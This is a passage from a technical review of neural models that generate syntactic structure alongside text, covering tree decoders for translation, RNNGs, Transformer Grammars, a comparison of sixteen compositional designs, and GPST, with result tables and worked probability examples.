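| Eriguchi and colleagues | Japanese | 100,000 | 17.88 | 18.84 |
| Gū and colleagues | German | 227,000 | 22.83 | 25.36 |

Most of the gains are about one point or less, and they are not always stable. On the previous year's news test, Aharoni and Goldberg's large system gained only 0.03. The baselines also vary as much as the gains do. With the small German corpus, Aharoni and Goldberg's tree system scored 16.13, below the 16.61 that Eriguchi and colleagues got from a plain decoder on the same corpus and test. The two studies split words differently and used different settings, so part of the apparent benefit of syntax may come from a weak baseline.

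Two comparisons suggest that the syntax has to be closely connected to the words to help much. When Nădejde and colleagues used separate decoders for the words and the types, with only the encoder shared, single systems gained 0.4 points on German and 0.3 on Romanian, compared with 1.0 and 1.1 when one decoder produced both. When Eriguchi and colleagues removed the stack, which combines phrases, the score on Japanese development data fell from 18.60 to 17.58, slightly below the plain decoder's 17.75.

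### Trees that contain no syntax

A tree decoder differs from a plain one in more than syntax. It takes additional steps, for example, and it lays out part of the sentence before writing the words. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their decoder on trees that carry no syntactic information. They made these balanced binary trees by repeatedly cutting the sentence in half, wherever the cut happened to fall, and gave every node the same blank label. They built a second version by pairing neighbouring words first. For the example sentence, the two versions are:

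```
[[[Jane had] a] [cat .]]
[[[Jane had] [a cat]] .]
```

Both group the subject with the verb, and one also splits "a cat". The researchers also tested dependency trees and parse trees with blank labels, and ran their own versions of the bracketed-tree and word-type systems. In one word-type system, they replaced every type with the same blank symbol.

| Decoder | What it adds to the words | Japanese, 405,000 pairs (BLEU) | German, 200,000 pairs (BLEU) | Oromo, 6,500 pairs (BLEU) |
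|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 21.10 | 32.26 | 10.90 |
| Interleaved | Word types | 22.44 | 32.84 | 12.55 |
| Interleaved | Blank symbols | 21.31 | 33.10 | 11.96 |
| Bracketed text | Parse trees | 21.55 | 31.79 | 12.66 |
| Top-down | Parse trees | 21.59 | 31.93 | 11.43 |
| Top-down | Parse trees with blank labels | 22.72 | 31.21 | 11.35 |
| Top-down | Dependency trees | 21.41 | 31.23 | 8.40 |
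| Top-down | Balanced binary trees | 23.14 | 32.65 | 13.10 |

The top-down decoder did best with balanced trees in all three languages, scoring 0.7 to 1.7 points higher than with labelled parse trees. With parse trees, it scored about half a point higher than the plain decoder on Japanese and Oromo and 0.3 lower on German. Balanced trees don't indicate which noun is the subject, so their advantage must come from something else.

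Balanced trees probably help partly by making the decoder plan ahead. A balanced tree's shape depends only on the number of words, so the decoder has to settle roughly how long the sentence will be, and each word comes with information about its position. Wang and colleagues found that translations built on balanced trees were closer to the reference in length than those built on parse trees. They suggest that parse trees make length harder to control because sentences with similar numbers of words can have trees of very different depths. The balanced-tree decoder beat the parse-tree decoder at every sentence length. *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (2018) reports that encoders also did better with trees without syntax than with parse trees, and attributes the success of balanced trees to their being shallow and even.

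However, the comparison is flawed because Wang and colleagues trained the balanced-tree system on both versions of every tree, which doubled its training data. They say this raised accuracy slightly but give no scores without the extra data, so the exact size of the advantage is unknown. Parse trees are also at a disadvantage that has little to do with their content, because the decoder can use only rules that occurred in its training data. A new sentence may need a rule that the training data lacks, such as a rule for a noun phrase with an unusual series of modifiers, whereas a few rules are enough to build any balanced tree.

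The blank symbols are a cleaner control because the two interleaved systems differ only in whether the added symbols mean anything. On Japanese, blank symbols raised the score by 0.2 points, and replacing them with real types added another 1.1. On Oromo, blank symbols added 1.1 and real types another 0.6. On German, blank symbols added 0.8, but replacing them with real types lowered the score by 0.3. So syntax probably contributed something on Japanese, but some of the gain elsewhere came from giving the decoder an extra step before each word. The 0.6 difference on Oromo is uncertain, because the scores are averages of six runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6.

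This does not contradict the finding by McCoy and colleagues that their tree network learned the hierarchical rule for questions only when given correct trees. Their test checked one word that depended on the sentence's structure. Wang and colleagues measured BLEU, which depends on every word, so trees that help with length and word position can raise it even if they don't affect agreement or attachment.

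### What BLEU can detect

BLEU is based on sequences of one to four words. If pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference translation, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is 1 unless the output is too short, in which case it is lower. Researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set, but a single sentence shows the problem. Suppose the reference is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table":

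| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | B | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet is on the table | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1 | 60 |
| The cabinet keys are on the table | 7/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 36 |

The ungrammatical output scores much higher than the grammatical one. Across a test set, a system could fix many agreement errors with little effect on BLEU, or gain a BLEU point by choosing more of the reference's words. Isabelle and colleagues had already found such a mismatch when comparing two real systems with their challenge set. Gū and colleagues note that verbs are crucial to understanding a sentence but contribute only marginally to BLEU.

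None of these studies tested its system on a challenge set. Sennrich's contrastive pairs already existed and covered long-distance agreement, but they were only for translation into German, and nearly all the syntactic decoders produced English. Aharoni and Goldberg suggested a contrastive evaluation as future work.

Nădejde and colleagues came closest to testing particular constructions. They grouped the test sentences by construction and computed BLEU for each group. Word types raised the score in every group for Romanian, and in every group for German except sentences with control and raising verbs, such as "promise" and "seem", where it fell slightly. But BLEU covers the whole sentence, so these scores do not show whether the construction itself was right. The groups are also broad. The group for prepositional attachment contained 2,321 of the 2,994 German test sentences, so its score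 is necessarily close to the overall one. A few example translations give more direct evidence. In one, the plain system wrote "find out about what others are talking about", while the system with word types put "about" only at the end.

Aharoni and Goldberg asked people to compare translations of 500 sentences, with two judges for each. The judges favoured the tree system on 186 sentences and the plain system on 154, and disagreed or had no preference on the rest. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. The judges gave an overall preference, which need not concern syntax. The tree system reordered words more, as translation from German often requires. The plain system already used more relative pronouns than the human translators, and the tree system used even more, so producing more syntactic structure did not always bring the output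 closer to human English.

Two of the studies also used RIBES, a measure of word order. RIBES rose for all four languages in Eriguchi and colleagues' experiments, including German, where BLEU fell. Gū and colleagues' basic tree decoder gained 0.7 BLEU points, but its RIBES score fell from 81.5 to 80.4. The version with the extra connections improved on both measures. Better word order is some evidence of better syntax, but it could also come from the better planning that balanced trees seem to provide.

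A formal grammar would have offered another test. Wei, Pham and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Syntactic Properties of Seq2seq Output with a Broad Coverage HPSG*, ran the output of a plain French-English system through a detailed grammar of English, and the grammar could parse over 93% of the sentences. The system mainly struggled to match how often human translators use rarer constructions. Plain decoders of the period therefore already wrote mostly well-formed English. This left a syntactic decoder relatively few errors to fix, and made an overall score even less likely to show whether it had fixed them.

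### Longer outputs and harder search

Writing syntax as text lengthens the output and slows training. In Nădejde and colleagues' system, adding word types raised the average output from 22.7 tokens to 44, and the same amount of training took ten and a half hours instead of the plain system's six. Aharoni and Goldberg's linearised trees averaged about 50 tokens, and the tree system trained for two weeks on one graphics card, compared with one week for the plain system.

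Search also becomes harder, because the same words can have several trees. The probability of a translation y is then a sum over its possible trees t:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y, t | x)

Beam search scores each combination of words and tree separately. Suppose one translation has two possible trees with a probability of 0.2 each, and another has a single tree with a probability of 0.3. The first translation is more probable overall, at 0.4, but the search ranks the second higher. Candidates with the same words but different trees can also take up places in the beam that a plain decoder would use for different wordings.

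### Transformers and large language models

The early systems were all recurrent. Saunders, Stahlberg and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-representation Ensembles and Delayed SGD Updates Improve Syntax-based NMT*, repeated the comparison with Transformers trained on a million Japanese-English pairs. At first, a compact version of the linearised tree scored 25.6 BLEU and plain text scored 27.5. They suspected that long outputs made training noisy because each batch held fewer sentences. When they averaged gradients over eight batches before each update, the compact tree rose to 28.7 and plain text to 28.9. The full bracketed tree scored 28.4, and a part-of-speech tag before each word scored 29.1.

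Better training therefore recovered most of the translation quality lost by adding syntax, but did not make syntax clearly beneficial. Saunders and colleagues point out that the one-point gain Eriguchi and colleagues found on Japanese started from a much lower baseline. Combining a plain system with one that wrote compact trees gave 29.4, only 0.2 more than combining two plain systems.

Later results are more favourable. *Explicit Syntactic Guidance for Neural Text Generation* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes a Transformer that starts with a single symbol for the whole text and expands it level by level, for instance from "\<NP\> \<VP\> ." to "Jane had \<NP\> ." to "Jane had a cat ." It improved on a plain Transformer of similar size by 1.5 BLEU points for Chinese to English, 0.8 for Romanian to English, 0.9 for German to English and 0.4 for English to German. The last gain may be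 the smallest because the German parser was less accurate than the English one (F1 of 92.1 compared with 96.3).

To imitate a poor parser, Li and colleagues replaced some of the phrase labels in the Romanian-English data with random ones. BLEU fell from 34.9 to 34.6 with 20% of the labels replaced, and to 32.3 with 40%, below the plain system's 34.1. This shows that bad labels do harm, but it is not evidence that accurate ones help, since random labels mislead the decoder and blank ones do not. The source of the gains remains unclear without a test on balanced or blank trees. Their system also translates at about half the speed of a plain one. *Syntactically Supervised Transformers for Faster Neural Machine Translation* (2019) had instead used syntax to speed up translation, by first predicting a short outline of phrases.

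Little work from 2025 and 2026 addresses target-side syntax in translation. The main exception, *Top-down string-to-dependency Neural Machine Translation* (Kondo, Sudoh and Matsumoto, 2026), compares a recurrent decoder that builds a dependency tree from the top down with a plain Transformer. On the standard Romanian-English test, the tree decoder scored 34.17 BLEU and the Transformer 33.93. Kondo and colleagues also grouped sentences from another corpus by their number of verbs. The tree decoder scored higher in every group with at least one verb, but its lead was usually smaller than the variation in scores between random samples. The largest difference was for sentences with seven verbs, where the tree decoder scored 35.94 and the Transformer 34.95.

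They conclude that their decoder generalises much better to sentences longer than those in training, but they do not break down their scores by the length of the sentences each system was trained on. The two systems also differ in more than syntax, and the study includes neither balanced trees nor a challenge set.

Li and colleagues left large language models to future work, and there seems to be no published test of one that writes target syntax as it translates. The likely benefit is also smaller now, since the WMT25 results for Russian show few remaining errors in basic clause structure. Some of the other remaining errors, such as the wrong verb form for a completed action, involve distinctions that a constituency tree does not record.

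## Language models that generate a parse tree with the sentence

Several of the translation decoders from 2017 and 2018 generated a parse tree along with the sentence, but BLEU could not show whether the tree made the sentence more grammatical. Syntactic language models also predict a sentence's structure together with its words, but without a source sentence. Researchers have tested them on subject-verb agreement and on the surprisal suites of Hu and colleagues, which give more direct evidence about grammar.

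### One sentence with two trees

Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, generate a sentence with three kinds of action:

- Open a phrase with a label such as NP or VP.
- Write a word.
- Close the most recent phrase that is still open.

"They can fish" has two parse trees, one in which they are able to fish and one in which they put fish in cans.

```
(S (NP They ) (VP can (VP fish ) ) )
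(S (NP They ) (VP can (NP fish ) ) )
```

Each tree corresponds to exactly one series of actions, in this case eleven. A few restrictions keep the output well formed, such as a ban on closing a phrase that has nothing in it yet. The model gives each action a probability that depends on the earlier ones, so the chain rule applies to actions just as it applies to words in an ordinary decoder. For words x, tree y and actions a₁ to aₙ,

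p(x, y) = p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × … × p(aₙ | a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

With invented numbers, the calculation for the two trees might look like this:

| Actions | Able to fish | Put fish in cans |
|---|---|---|
| The first six, up to "can" | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Open the next phrase | VP: 0.6 | NP: 0.1 |
| Write "fish" | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Close the three open phrases | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint probability p(x, y) | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

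The probability of the sentence is the sum over all its trees:

p(x) = Σ p(x, y)

If these were the only two trees, p(x) would be 5 × 10⁻⁷. The model can also serve as a parser, and it would rank the first reading higher because the first tree accounts for 60% of that total.

Longer sentences have far too many trees to add up their probabilities one by one. A chart does not help, because the probability of each action depends on everything that came before it. Dyer and colleagues therefore trained a separate parser, q, which takes the finished sentence as input and produces trees for it. They drew trees at random from q and averaged the ratio p(x, y) / q(y | x). Suppose q produces the first tree 75% of the time and the second 25%. The ratios are then 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 8 × 10⁻⁷, and their average over many draws approaches 0.75 × 4 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.25 × 8 × 10⁻⁷, again 5 × 10⁻⁷.

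### Word-synchronous beam search

The surprisal suites require the probability of a word given only the words before it, which is also a sum over the partial trees the model could have built so far. Counting only the two continuations in the table, the probability of "fish" after "They can" is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.001, a surprisal of about 10 bits.

A parser that needs the finished sentence cannot propose these partial trees, so researchers look for the most probable ones with beam search. Ordinary beam search compares candidates that have the same number of actions. This works badly here because there are only a few ways to open or close a phrase but tens of thousands of possible words, so opening or closing a phrase tends to have a higher probability than generating a word. For example, one candidate might continue "They can (VP" with "fish", at a probability of 0.001, while another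 opens a further phrase, at a probability of 0.05. The second then appears 50 times more probable, but only because its next word has not been generated yet. The beam can therefore fill up with candidates that keep opening phrases.

Word-synchronous beam search, which Stern and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares candidates only when they contain the same number of words. Between two words, a candidate can take as many structural actions as it needs. Some further limits are still necessary. When Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025) ran the suites for *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, they kept 300 candidates and allowed at most three opening actions in a row.

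### Recurrent neural network grammars

A model can treat the actions as a longer string of tokens, as Choe and Charniak did in 2016 with an LSTM that wrote bracketed trees. The recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) of Dyer and colleagues instead keeps the partly built tree on a stack, a list in which items are added and removed only at the end. When it closes a phrase, it takes the parts off the stack, computes a single vector from them and puts that vector back, a step called composition.

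The difference is easy to see just before the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". These are the items that each model has in front of it, with square brackets around a composed phrase:

```
Bracketed text:  (S | (NP | (NP | The | keys | ) | (PP | to | (NP | the | cabinet | ) | ) | ) | (VP
Stack:           (S | [The keys to the cabinet] | (VP
```

The bracketed text has fifteen items, and "cabinet" is closer to the verb than "keys". The stack has three items, and the whole subject is next to the verb phrase. If the subject's vector records that its main noun is plural, the model can choose between "is" and "are" using a nearby item.

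To compute a phrase's vector, the network combines the final states of two LSTMs. Both read the phrase's label first, then one reads its parts from left to right and the other from right to left. The original RNNG also keeps a record of its earlier words and actions, so it does not depend entirely on composed phrases.

Dyer and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) on the Penn Treebank. The model reached a perplexity of 105.2, compared with 113.4 for an LSTM that predicted only words. On Chinese, the RNNG's perplexity was 148.5 and the LSTM's was 207.3. As an English parser, the RNNG scored 93.3 F1, the best result at the time.

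These are corrected figures. In the first published version, a programming error made the composition function skip the last part of every phrase and read the label again, so "the hungry cat" became "the hungry NP". Comparing the two versions shows what composition contributes, because the last word of an English noun phrase, which the error removed, is often its main noun. Fixing the error raised parsing accuracy from 92.4 to 93.3 and lowered Chinese perplexity from 171.9 to 148.5, but English perplexity rose slightly, from 102.4 to 105.2. Dyer and colleagues conclude that passing information up the tree is crucial. The parsing results support this better than the English perplexity does.

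### Agreement with several attractors

In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) tested RNNGs on the agreement sentences that Linzen and colleagues had taken from Wikipedia. They found that an LSTM trained only to predict words could do well on them if it was large enough, contrary to what Linzen and colleagues had concluded in 2016. They then trained an RNNG on about 140,000 of the sentences, using trees from an automatic parser.

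*Scalable Syntactic Inductive Biases for Neural Language Models*, Kuncoro's 2022 doctoral thesis, gives the detailed figures and adds a control. In over 70% of the sentences, the subject is the first noun, so a model can often choose the right verb form by remembering that noun and ignoring the structure. To break this pattern, Kuncoro put a clause such as "The scientist thinks that" in front of "the parts of the river valley have". The first noun is now the singular "scientist", but the verb must still be plural.

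| Attractors | LSTM (%) | LSTM, added clause (%) | RNNG (%) | RNNG, added clause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| 1 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| 2 | 94.3 | 88.0 | 94.3 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 79.1 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| 4 | 86.2 | 73.6 | 90.6 | 88.0 |
| 5 | 82.3 | – | 88.0 | 85.4 |

On the original sentences, the RNNG is clearly better only with four or five attractors, where it makes about a third fewer errors. With one attractor or none, it does slightly worse. Kuncoro suggests this is because extra actions, such as closing the noun phrase and opening the verb phrase, come between the subject and the verb.

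The gap between the models is much wider with the added clause. On sentences with four attractors, the clause lowers the LSTM's accuracy by almost 13 points, to just above the 68% that a model would get by always choosing the more common verb form. The RNNG loses fewer than three points. The RNNG's small drop is better evidence that it uses structure than its score on the original sentences, although the test rules out only one shortcut.

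Kuncoro and colleagues also trained an LSTM on bracketed trees, using Choe and Charniak's method. It was trained on the same trees as the RNNG but had no composition step, and its agreement accuracy was about the same as the plain LSTM's. Predicting the tree therefore did not help by itself in these recurrent networks. The plain LSTM had the best perplexity of the three, at 72.6, compared with 77.9 for the RNNG and 79.2 for the LSTM with brackets. Hu and colleagues later also found worse perplexity but better syntactic generalisation in their RNNG.

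RNNGs are difficult to train on large amounts of text. The tree determines which vectors the network combines and when, so each sentence needs a different series of computations, which makes it awkward to process many sentences at once.

### Composition through an attention mask

*Transformer Grammars* (2022) implements composition in a Transformer. Its attention mask depends on the parse tree and limits which earlier positions each position can attend to.

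The main difficulty is that a closing bracket has two jobs. The network has to summarise the phrase that has just ended, and it also has to predict the next action from the whole context. The model therefore receives every closing bracket twice. In "The keys are on the table", this happens after "keys":

| Input | What the network can use at this position | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| `keys` | `(S`, `(NP`, `The`, `keys` | Close the noun phrase |
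| `)`, first copy | Only the phrase that it closes | Nothing |
| `)`, second copy | `(S` and the vector for "The keys" | Open a verb phrase |
| `(VP` | `(S`, the vector for "The keys", `(VP` | Write "are" |

The first copy can use only the phrase, so its vector has to summarise it. After that, the mask hides "The" and "keys", and information about them has to come through the summary. The mask also hides the second copy from later positions. This works much like an RNNG's stack, but the training trees are known in advance, so a program can prepare the masks and the network can process all positions in parallel.

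Each layer of the Transformer can pass information up by only one level of nesting, a restriction that RNNGs do not have. With twelve layers, a word more than twelve levels down cannot affect the vector for the outermost phrase, though few English sentences are nested that deeply.

A more practical problem is that one vector may not hold all the information a later sentence depends on. *Transformer Grammars* reports that composition helped with single sentences but made perplexity worse on whole documents, and that the models were worse at copying earlier text. For example, a network will have difficulty repeating a name from the first paragraph exactly if it has access only to a summary of the sentence containing that name.

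### Sixteen designs

Transformer Grammars differ from ordinary decoders in several ways at once, so their results do not show which feature matters. Zhao and colleagues separated four choices and trained a model for every combination:

- **Shape of the trees.** A phrase can have any number of parts, or the tree can be binary, with every larger phrase split into two.
- **Order of the actions.** A top-down model opens and closes each phrase. A bottom-up model only closes them, which makes the sequence shorter.
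- **Composition.** The main Transformer can compute the phrase vectors through an attention mask, or a small separate Transformer can do it.
- **Access to the parts.** After composing a phrase, the model can hide its parts from later positions or leave them visible.

For "Write an essay quickly", the first two choices give these sequences:

| | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of parts | `( Write ( an essay ) quickly )` | `Write an essay ) quickly )` |
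| Binary | `( ( Write ( an essay ) ) quickly )` | `Write an essay ) ) quickly )` |

In a binary tree, a closing bracket always joins the last two items. In the bottom-up version of a non-binary tree, it can join two or more, so the model also has to predict where the phrase began.

All the models have twelve layers and are about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Zhao and colleagues trained them from scratch on newspaper text, using trees from an automatic parser. The trees have no labels such as NP or VP. The two baselines are a word-only model, which is an ordinary decoder, and a bracketed-tree model, which writes top-down trees as text, without composition.

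The word-only model had a perplexity of 17.31 and an SG score of 64.1. The bracketed-tree model had a perplexity of 19.97 and an SG score of 73.1. These are the results for the sixteen designs:

| Trees | Order | Composition | Perplexity, parts visible | SG, parts visible | Perplexity, parts hidden | SG, parts hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Bottom-up | Separate | 20.51 | 80.1 | 24.15 | 82.4 |
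| Binary | Bottom-up | Main Transformer | 19.99 | 77.5 | 21.32 | 79.7 |
| Binary | Top-down | Separate | 23.62 | 80.2 | 27.21 | 80.9 |
| Binary | Top-down | Main Transformer | 22.02 | 79.4 | 26.50 | 80.9 |
| Any number of parts | Bottom-up | Separate | 23.85 | 40.8 | 24.07 | 51.8 |
| Any number of parts | Bottom-up | Main Transformer | 19.36 | 79.6 | 22.01 | 73.4 |
| Any number of parts | Top-down | Separate | 20.88 | 51.1 | 25.15 | 51.9 |
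| Any number of parts | Top-down | Main Transformer | 18.11 | 78.1 | 22.30 | 75.6 |

Twelve of the sixteen designs score 9 to 18 points above the word-only model on the suites. All twelve also beat the bracketed-tree model, though the weakest by only 0.3 points. The best four beat both baselines on all six groups of constructions. The design closest to Transformer Grammars (the last row with hidden parts) scores 75.6, the second-lowest of the twelve.

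Hiding the parts of a phrase worsens perplexity in all eight comparisons. But with binary trees it raises the SG score by 0.7 to 2.3 points, perhaps because the network has to learn better summaries when it has only those to use. With non-binary trees, hiding the parts lowers the score when the main Transformer does the composing.

Neither top-down nor bottom-up order is clearly better. Kuncoro and colleagues found that top-down RNNGs learned agreement best, but a bottom-up design has the highest SG score here. Among designs with binary trees and composition in the main Transformer, the top-down one scores higher. Zhao and colleagues retrained only one design with different random seeds. Its SG score varied little (standard deviation 0.3), but the other designs may be less stable, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

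The four designs that combine a separate composition network with phrases of any length score only between 40.8 and 51.9, below the word-only model. Zhao and colleagues think the separate network, which adds only 5% to the number of parameters, is too small to handle a varying number of parts. That is plausible, but it may not be the only cause, because a bottom-up bracketed-tree model they trained on trees with phrases of any length scored just 36.0 without doing any composition. Part of the problem for the bottom-up designs may be that they have to predict where a phrase began, which is difficult, but this can't explain the low scores of the top-down designs, which don't have to predict it.

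### How much composition adds

The bracketed-tree baseline uses trees in which a phrase can have any number of parts, whereas the best designs use binary trees. Comparing them directly therefore mixes the effect of composition with the effect of the tree's shape. Zhao and colleagues report the missing baselines separately:

| Binary trees | No composition (SG) | Composition (SG, range of four designs) |
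|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 78.6 | 77.5–82.4 |
| Top-down | 78.1 | 79.4–80.9 |

A model that generates binary trees as plain brackets scores 78.6, compared with 64.1 for the word-only model. The best compositional design scores 3.8 points higher than the bracket model, so most of its 18-point advantage over the word-only model does not require composition.

This result differs from that of the LSTM that Kuncoro and colleagues trained on bracketed trees, which gained nothing on agreement. Part of the reason may be that a Transformer can attend directly to any earlier bracket, while an LSTM has to carry that information forward in its memory. The tests also differ, since agreement is only one of the six groups in the suites.

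### Correct trees and trivial trees

In several of the comparisons by Wang and colleagues, translation decoders had gained about as much from meaningless trees and blank symbols as from real syntax. To check whether extra steps also explain the higher SG scores, Zhao and colleagues trained bracketed-tree models on two fixed shapes:

```
Left-branching:   ( ( ( Write an ) essay ) quickly )
Right-branching:  ( Write ( an ( essay quickly ) ) )
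```

The left-branching model scored 54.2 on the suites and the right-branching model scored 42.5. The word-only model scored 64.1, and the model that generates correct binary trees in the same top-down order scored 78.1, so extra steps alone do not produce the gain.

The trivial trees even seem to do harm, possibly because a fixed shape separates related words with brackets that carry no information about how the words are related. These scores do not contradict the translation results, because Zhao and colleagues did not test balanced trees, which had worked best in translation, and the suites test grammar more directly than BLEU does.

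All sixteen designs use constituency trees. *Dependency Transformer Grammars* (2024) describes a Transformer that generates a sentence along with its dependency graph, and reports better perplexity and syntactic generalisation than constituency-based models. Zhao and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so it is unclear how it compares with their best design.

### Why the perplexities are upper bounds

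Every model that generates trees has a higher perplexity than the word-only model, but the figures are not quite comparable. The word-only model's perplexity is exact, while the others are estimates. For these, Zhao and colleagues used a parser to propose 300 different trees for each sentence and added up the joint probabilities of only those trees. Leaving out the other trees can only lower p(x) and therefore raise the perplexity.

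In the "They can fish" example, the full sum of 5 × 10⁻⁷ gives a perplexity of 126 per word. If the parser proposed only the first tree, the sum would be 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the same model would appear to have a perplexity of 149. The effect is smaller on real text but large enough to matter. The bracketed-tree model's perplexity falls from 20.99 with one tree per sentence to 19.97 with 300.

For documents, Zhao and colleagues made another approximation by keeping only the most probable tree for each earlier sentence. In principle, the model should consider every combination of those sentences' trees when it predicts the next sentence.

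The best of the sixteen designs has a perplexity of 18.11, only 0.8 above the word-only model, so the true difference for that design could be close to zero. The bound is less likely to explain the whole gap for designs that hide the parts of each phrase. With binary top-down trees, for instance, the perplexities are 26.50 and 27.21 when the parts are hidden, while the same method gives 22.02 and 23.62 when they are visible.

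### Summaries, dialogue and speed

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned eight of the designs and both baselines to summarise BBC news articles and to write the last turn of a conversation. They scored the outputs with ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences an output shares with a reference. The table shows the average of three versions of ROUGE, along with the time taken to generate each token.

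| Model | SG | Summaries (ROUGE) | Dialogue (ROUGE) | Time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-only | 64.1 | 18.82 | 10.38 | 5.6 |
| Bracketed tree, no composition | 73.1 | 20.88 | 11.04 | 50.9 |
| Binary, bottom-up, separate, visible | 80.1 | 20.33 | 10.59 | 26.1 |
| Binary, bottom-up, separate, hidden | 82.4 | 16.02 | 9.04 | 27.8 |
| Binary, bottom-up, main, visible | 77.5 | 20.29 | 9.51 | 57.1 |
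| Binary, bottom-up, main, hidden | 79.7 | 17.12 | 8.74 | 64.6 |
| Any number, bottom-up, main, visible | 79.6 | 20.44 | 10.19 | 65.5 |
| Any number, bottom-up, main, hidden | 73.4 | 16.68 | 8.72 | 71.1 |
| Any number, top-down, main, visible | 78.1 | 20.81 | 10.40 | 70.2 |
| Any number, top-down, main, hidden | 75.6 | 18.07 | 9.23 | 84.1 |

The design with the highest SG score produces the worst summaries by this measure. All four designs that hide the parts of phrases do worse than the word-only model on both tasks. This fits the earlier finding about copying, since a summary often has to repeat names from the article. All four designs with visible parts beat the word-only model on summaries, but only one clearly beats it on dialogue. The bracketed-tree model, which does no composition, is best on both tasks.

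These gains are weak evidence that generating a tree improves the text. The tree models received a parse of the article or conversation as input, while the word-only model received just the words. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this extra information could explain the better scores. The tree models also chose between two candidates in a beam, while the word-only model sampled a single continuation. Like BLEU, ROUGE changes little when a single verb is wrong. There was also no control with trivial trees on these tasks.

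The tree models are about 5 to 15 times slower than the word-only model, taking between 26 and 84 milliseconds per token compared with 5.6. They have to generate brackets as well as words and synchronise several candidates. Most of the designs also cannot use the fastest attention methods, which do not support their unusual masks. Composition is faster with a small separate network, because the main Transformer does not have to process each closing bracket twice.

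Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the parts visible unless syntax is the main concern, and using binary trees with a separate composition network when speed matters. That combination, in the third row, keeps most of the SG gain and is the fastest of the tree models. They note that their corpus was small and their network was an older design, so the recommendation may not hold for larger models. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind at the scale of current language models.

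### Models that learn their own trees

The models described so far need a parser to supply trees for their training text. Other models learn the trees while learning to generate sentences. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) describes an early example, which generates words and unlabelled binary trees. A second network, trained at the same time, proposes likely trees for each sentence.

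GPST, the Generative Pretrained Structured Transformer of 2024, does this with Transformers. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, explain its two parts:

1. An autoencoder reads the whole sentence. It works upward from words to longer phrases and computes a vector for each possible phrase it considers, then works downward to compute a vector for the context around each one. It learns by predicting each word from its context, and in the process it settles on a binary tree.
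2. A decoder generates the sentence from left to right. At each step it either writes a word or joins the last two items on its stack, and it learns to reproduce the autoencoder's tree.

The autoencoder's input includes words that the decoder has not yet reached, so the phrase vectors could leak those words to the decoder. To prevent this, training stops the decoder's word-prediction loss from updating some of the autoencoder's parameters.

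Arps and colleagues trained GPST and two other models that learn their own structure on about 100 million tokens of English. The other two, StructFormer and UDGN, predict missing words from both sides, so they are not decoders. Each network had about 15 million parameters. These are some of the results on BLiMP, with a plain Transformer for comparison:

| Phenomenon | Plain Transformer (%) | GPST (%) |
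|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 85.6 | 87.6 |
| Binding | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| Quantifiers | 64.2 | 69.0 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 75.1 | 67.7 |
| Islands | 60.2 | 50.6 |
| Agreement between determiner and noun | 93.8 | 83.0 |
| Ellipsis | 80.7 | 59.2 |
| All twelve phenomena | 76.3 | 72.4 |

GPST does better than the plain Transformer on subject-verb agreement, where a model with trees should have an advantage, but it does worse on seven of the twelve phenomena and scores almost four points lower overall. The comparison is not entirely fair to GPST, because the plain Transformer uses the words on both sides of each word, and such models tend to do better on BLiMP than decoders of the same size. GPST takes nearly three times as long to train for the same number of steps.

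GPST did better on artificial bracket languages. In one, some brackets can match more than one type, much as "fish" can be singular or plural. On strings longer than those in training, GPST distinguished correct from incorrect brackets more accurately than the plain Transformer and the other two models. Its accuracy also fell the least when the matching brackets were far apart. Real English is much more ambiguous than these languages, so this shows only that the design can learn nested structure when it is easy to detect.

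The English trees are not very close to a parser's. One GPST model scored 41.1 F1 against the parser's trees. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a binary tree contains more phrases than an ordinary one, but its trees still contained only 55% of the parser's phrases. The trees also vary between training runs. When Arps and colleagues trained GPST three times on the same text, its trees were 16%, 30% and 40% similar to purely left-branching ones. If the model were learning the structure of English, one would expect the three runs to agree more closely.

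A model might still benefit from trees that a linguist would reject, as the balanced trees in translation showed, but the evidence for parser-supplied trees is much stronger. The GPST-like design that Zhao and colleagues trained on a parser's trees scored 16 points higher on the suites than its word-only baseline, while GPST with learned trees scored lower on BLiMP than the plain Transformer. The two studies used different tests, training text, model sizes and baselines, so this does not prove that the source of the trees caused the difference. A direct test would train the same decoder on the same text, once with a parser's trees and once with trees it learns itself.

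## Feeding syntax through attention, and adding it to trained models

Writing brackets slows a model down, and the extra symbols make it harder to build on a trained model. Some newer designs keep the original vocabulary, so the decoder writes only words. They use a record of the sentence's structure to change how much each earlier word influences the next one. Researchers can add such a record to an existing model, which lets them test whether explicit syntax still helps a decoder that has already learned from billions of words.

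### Pushdown Layers

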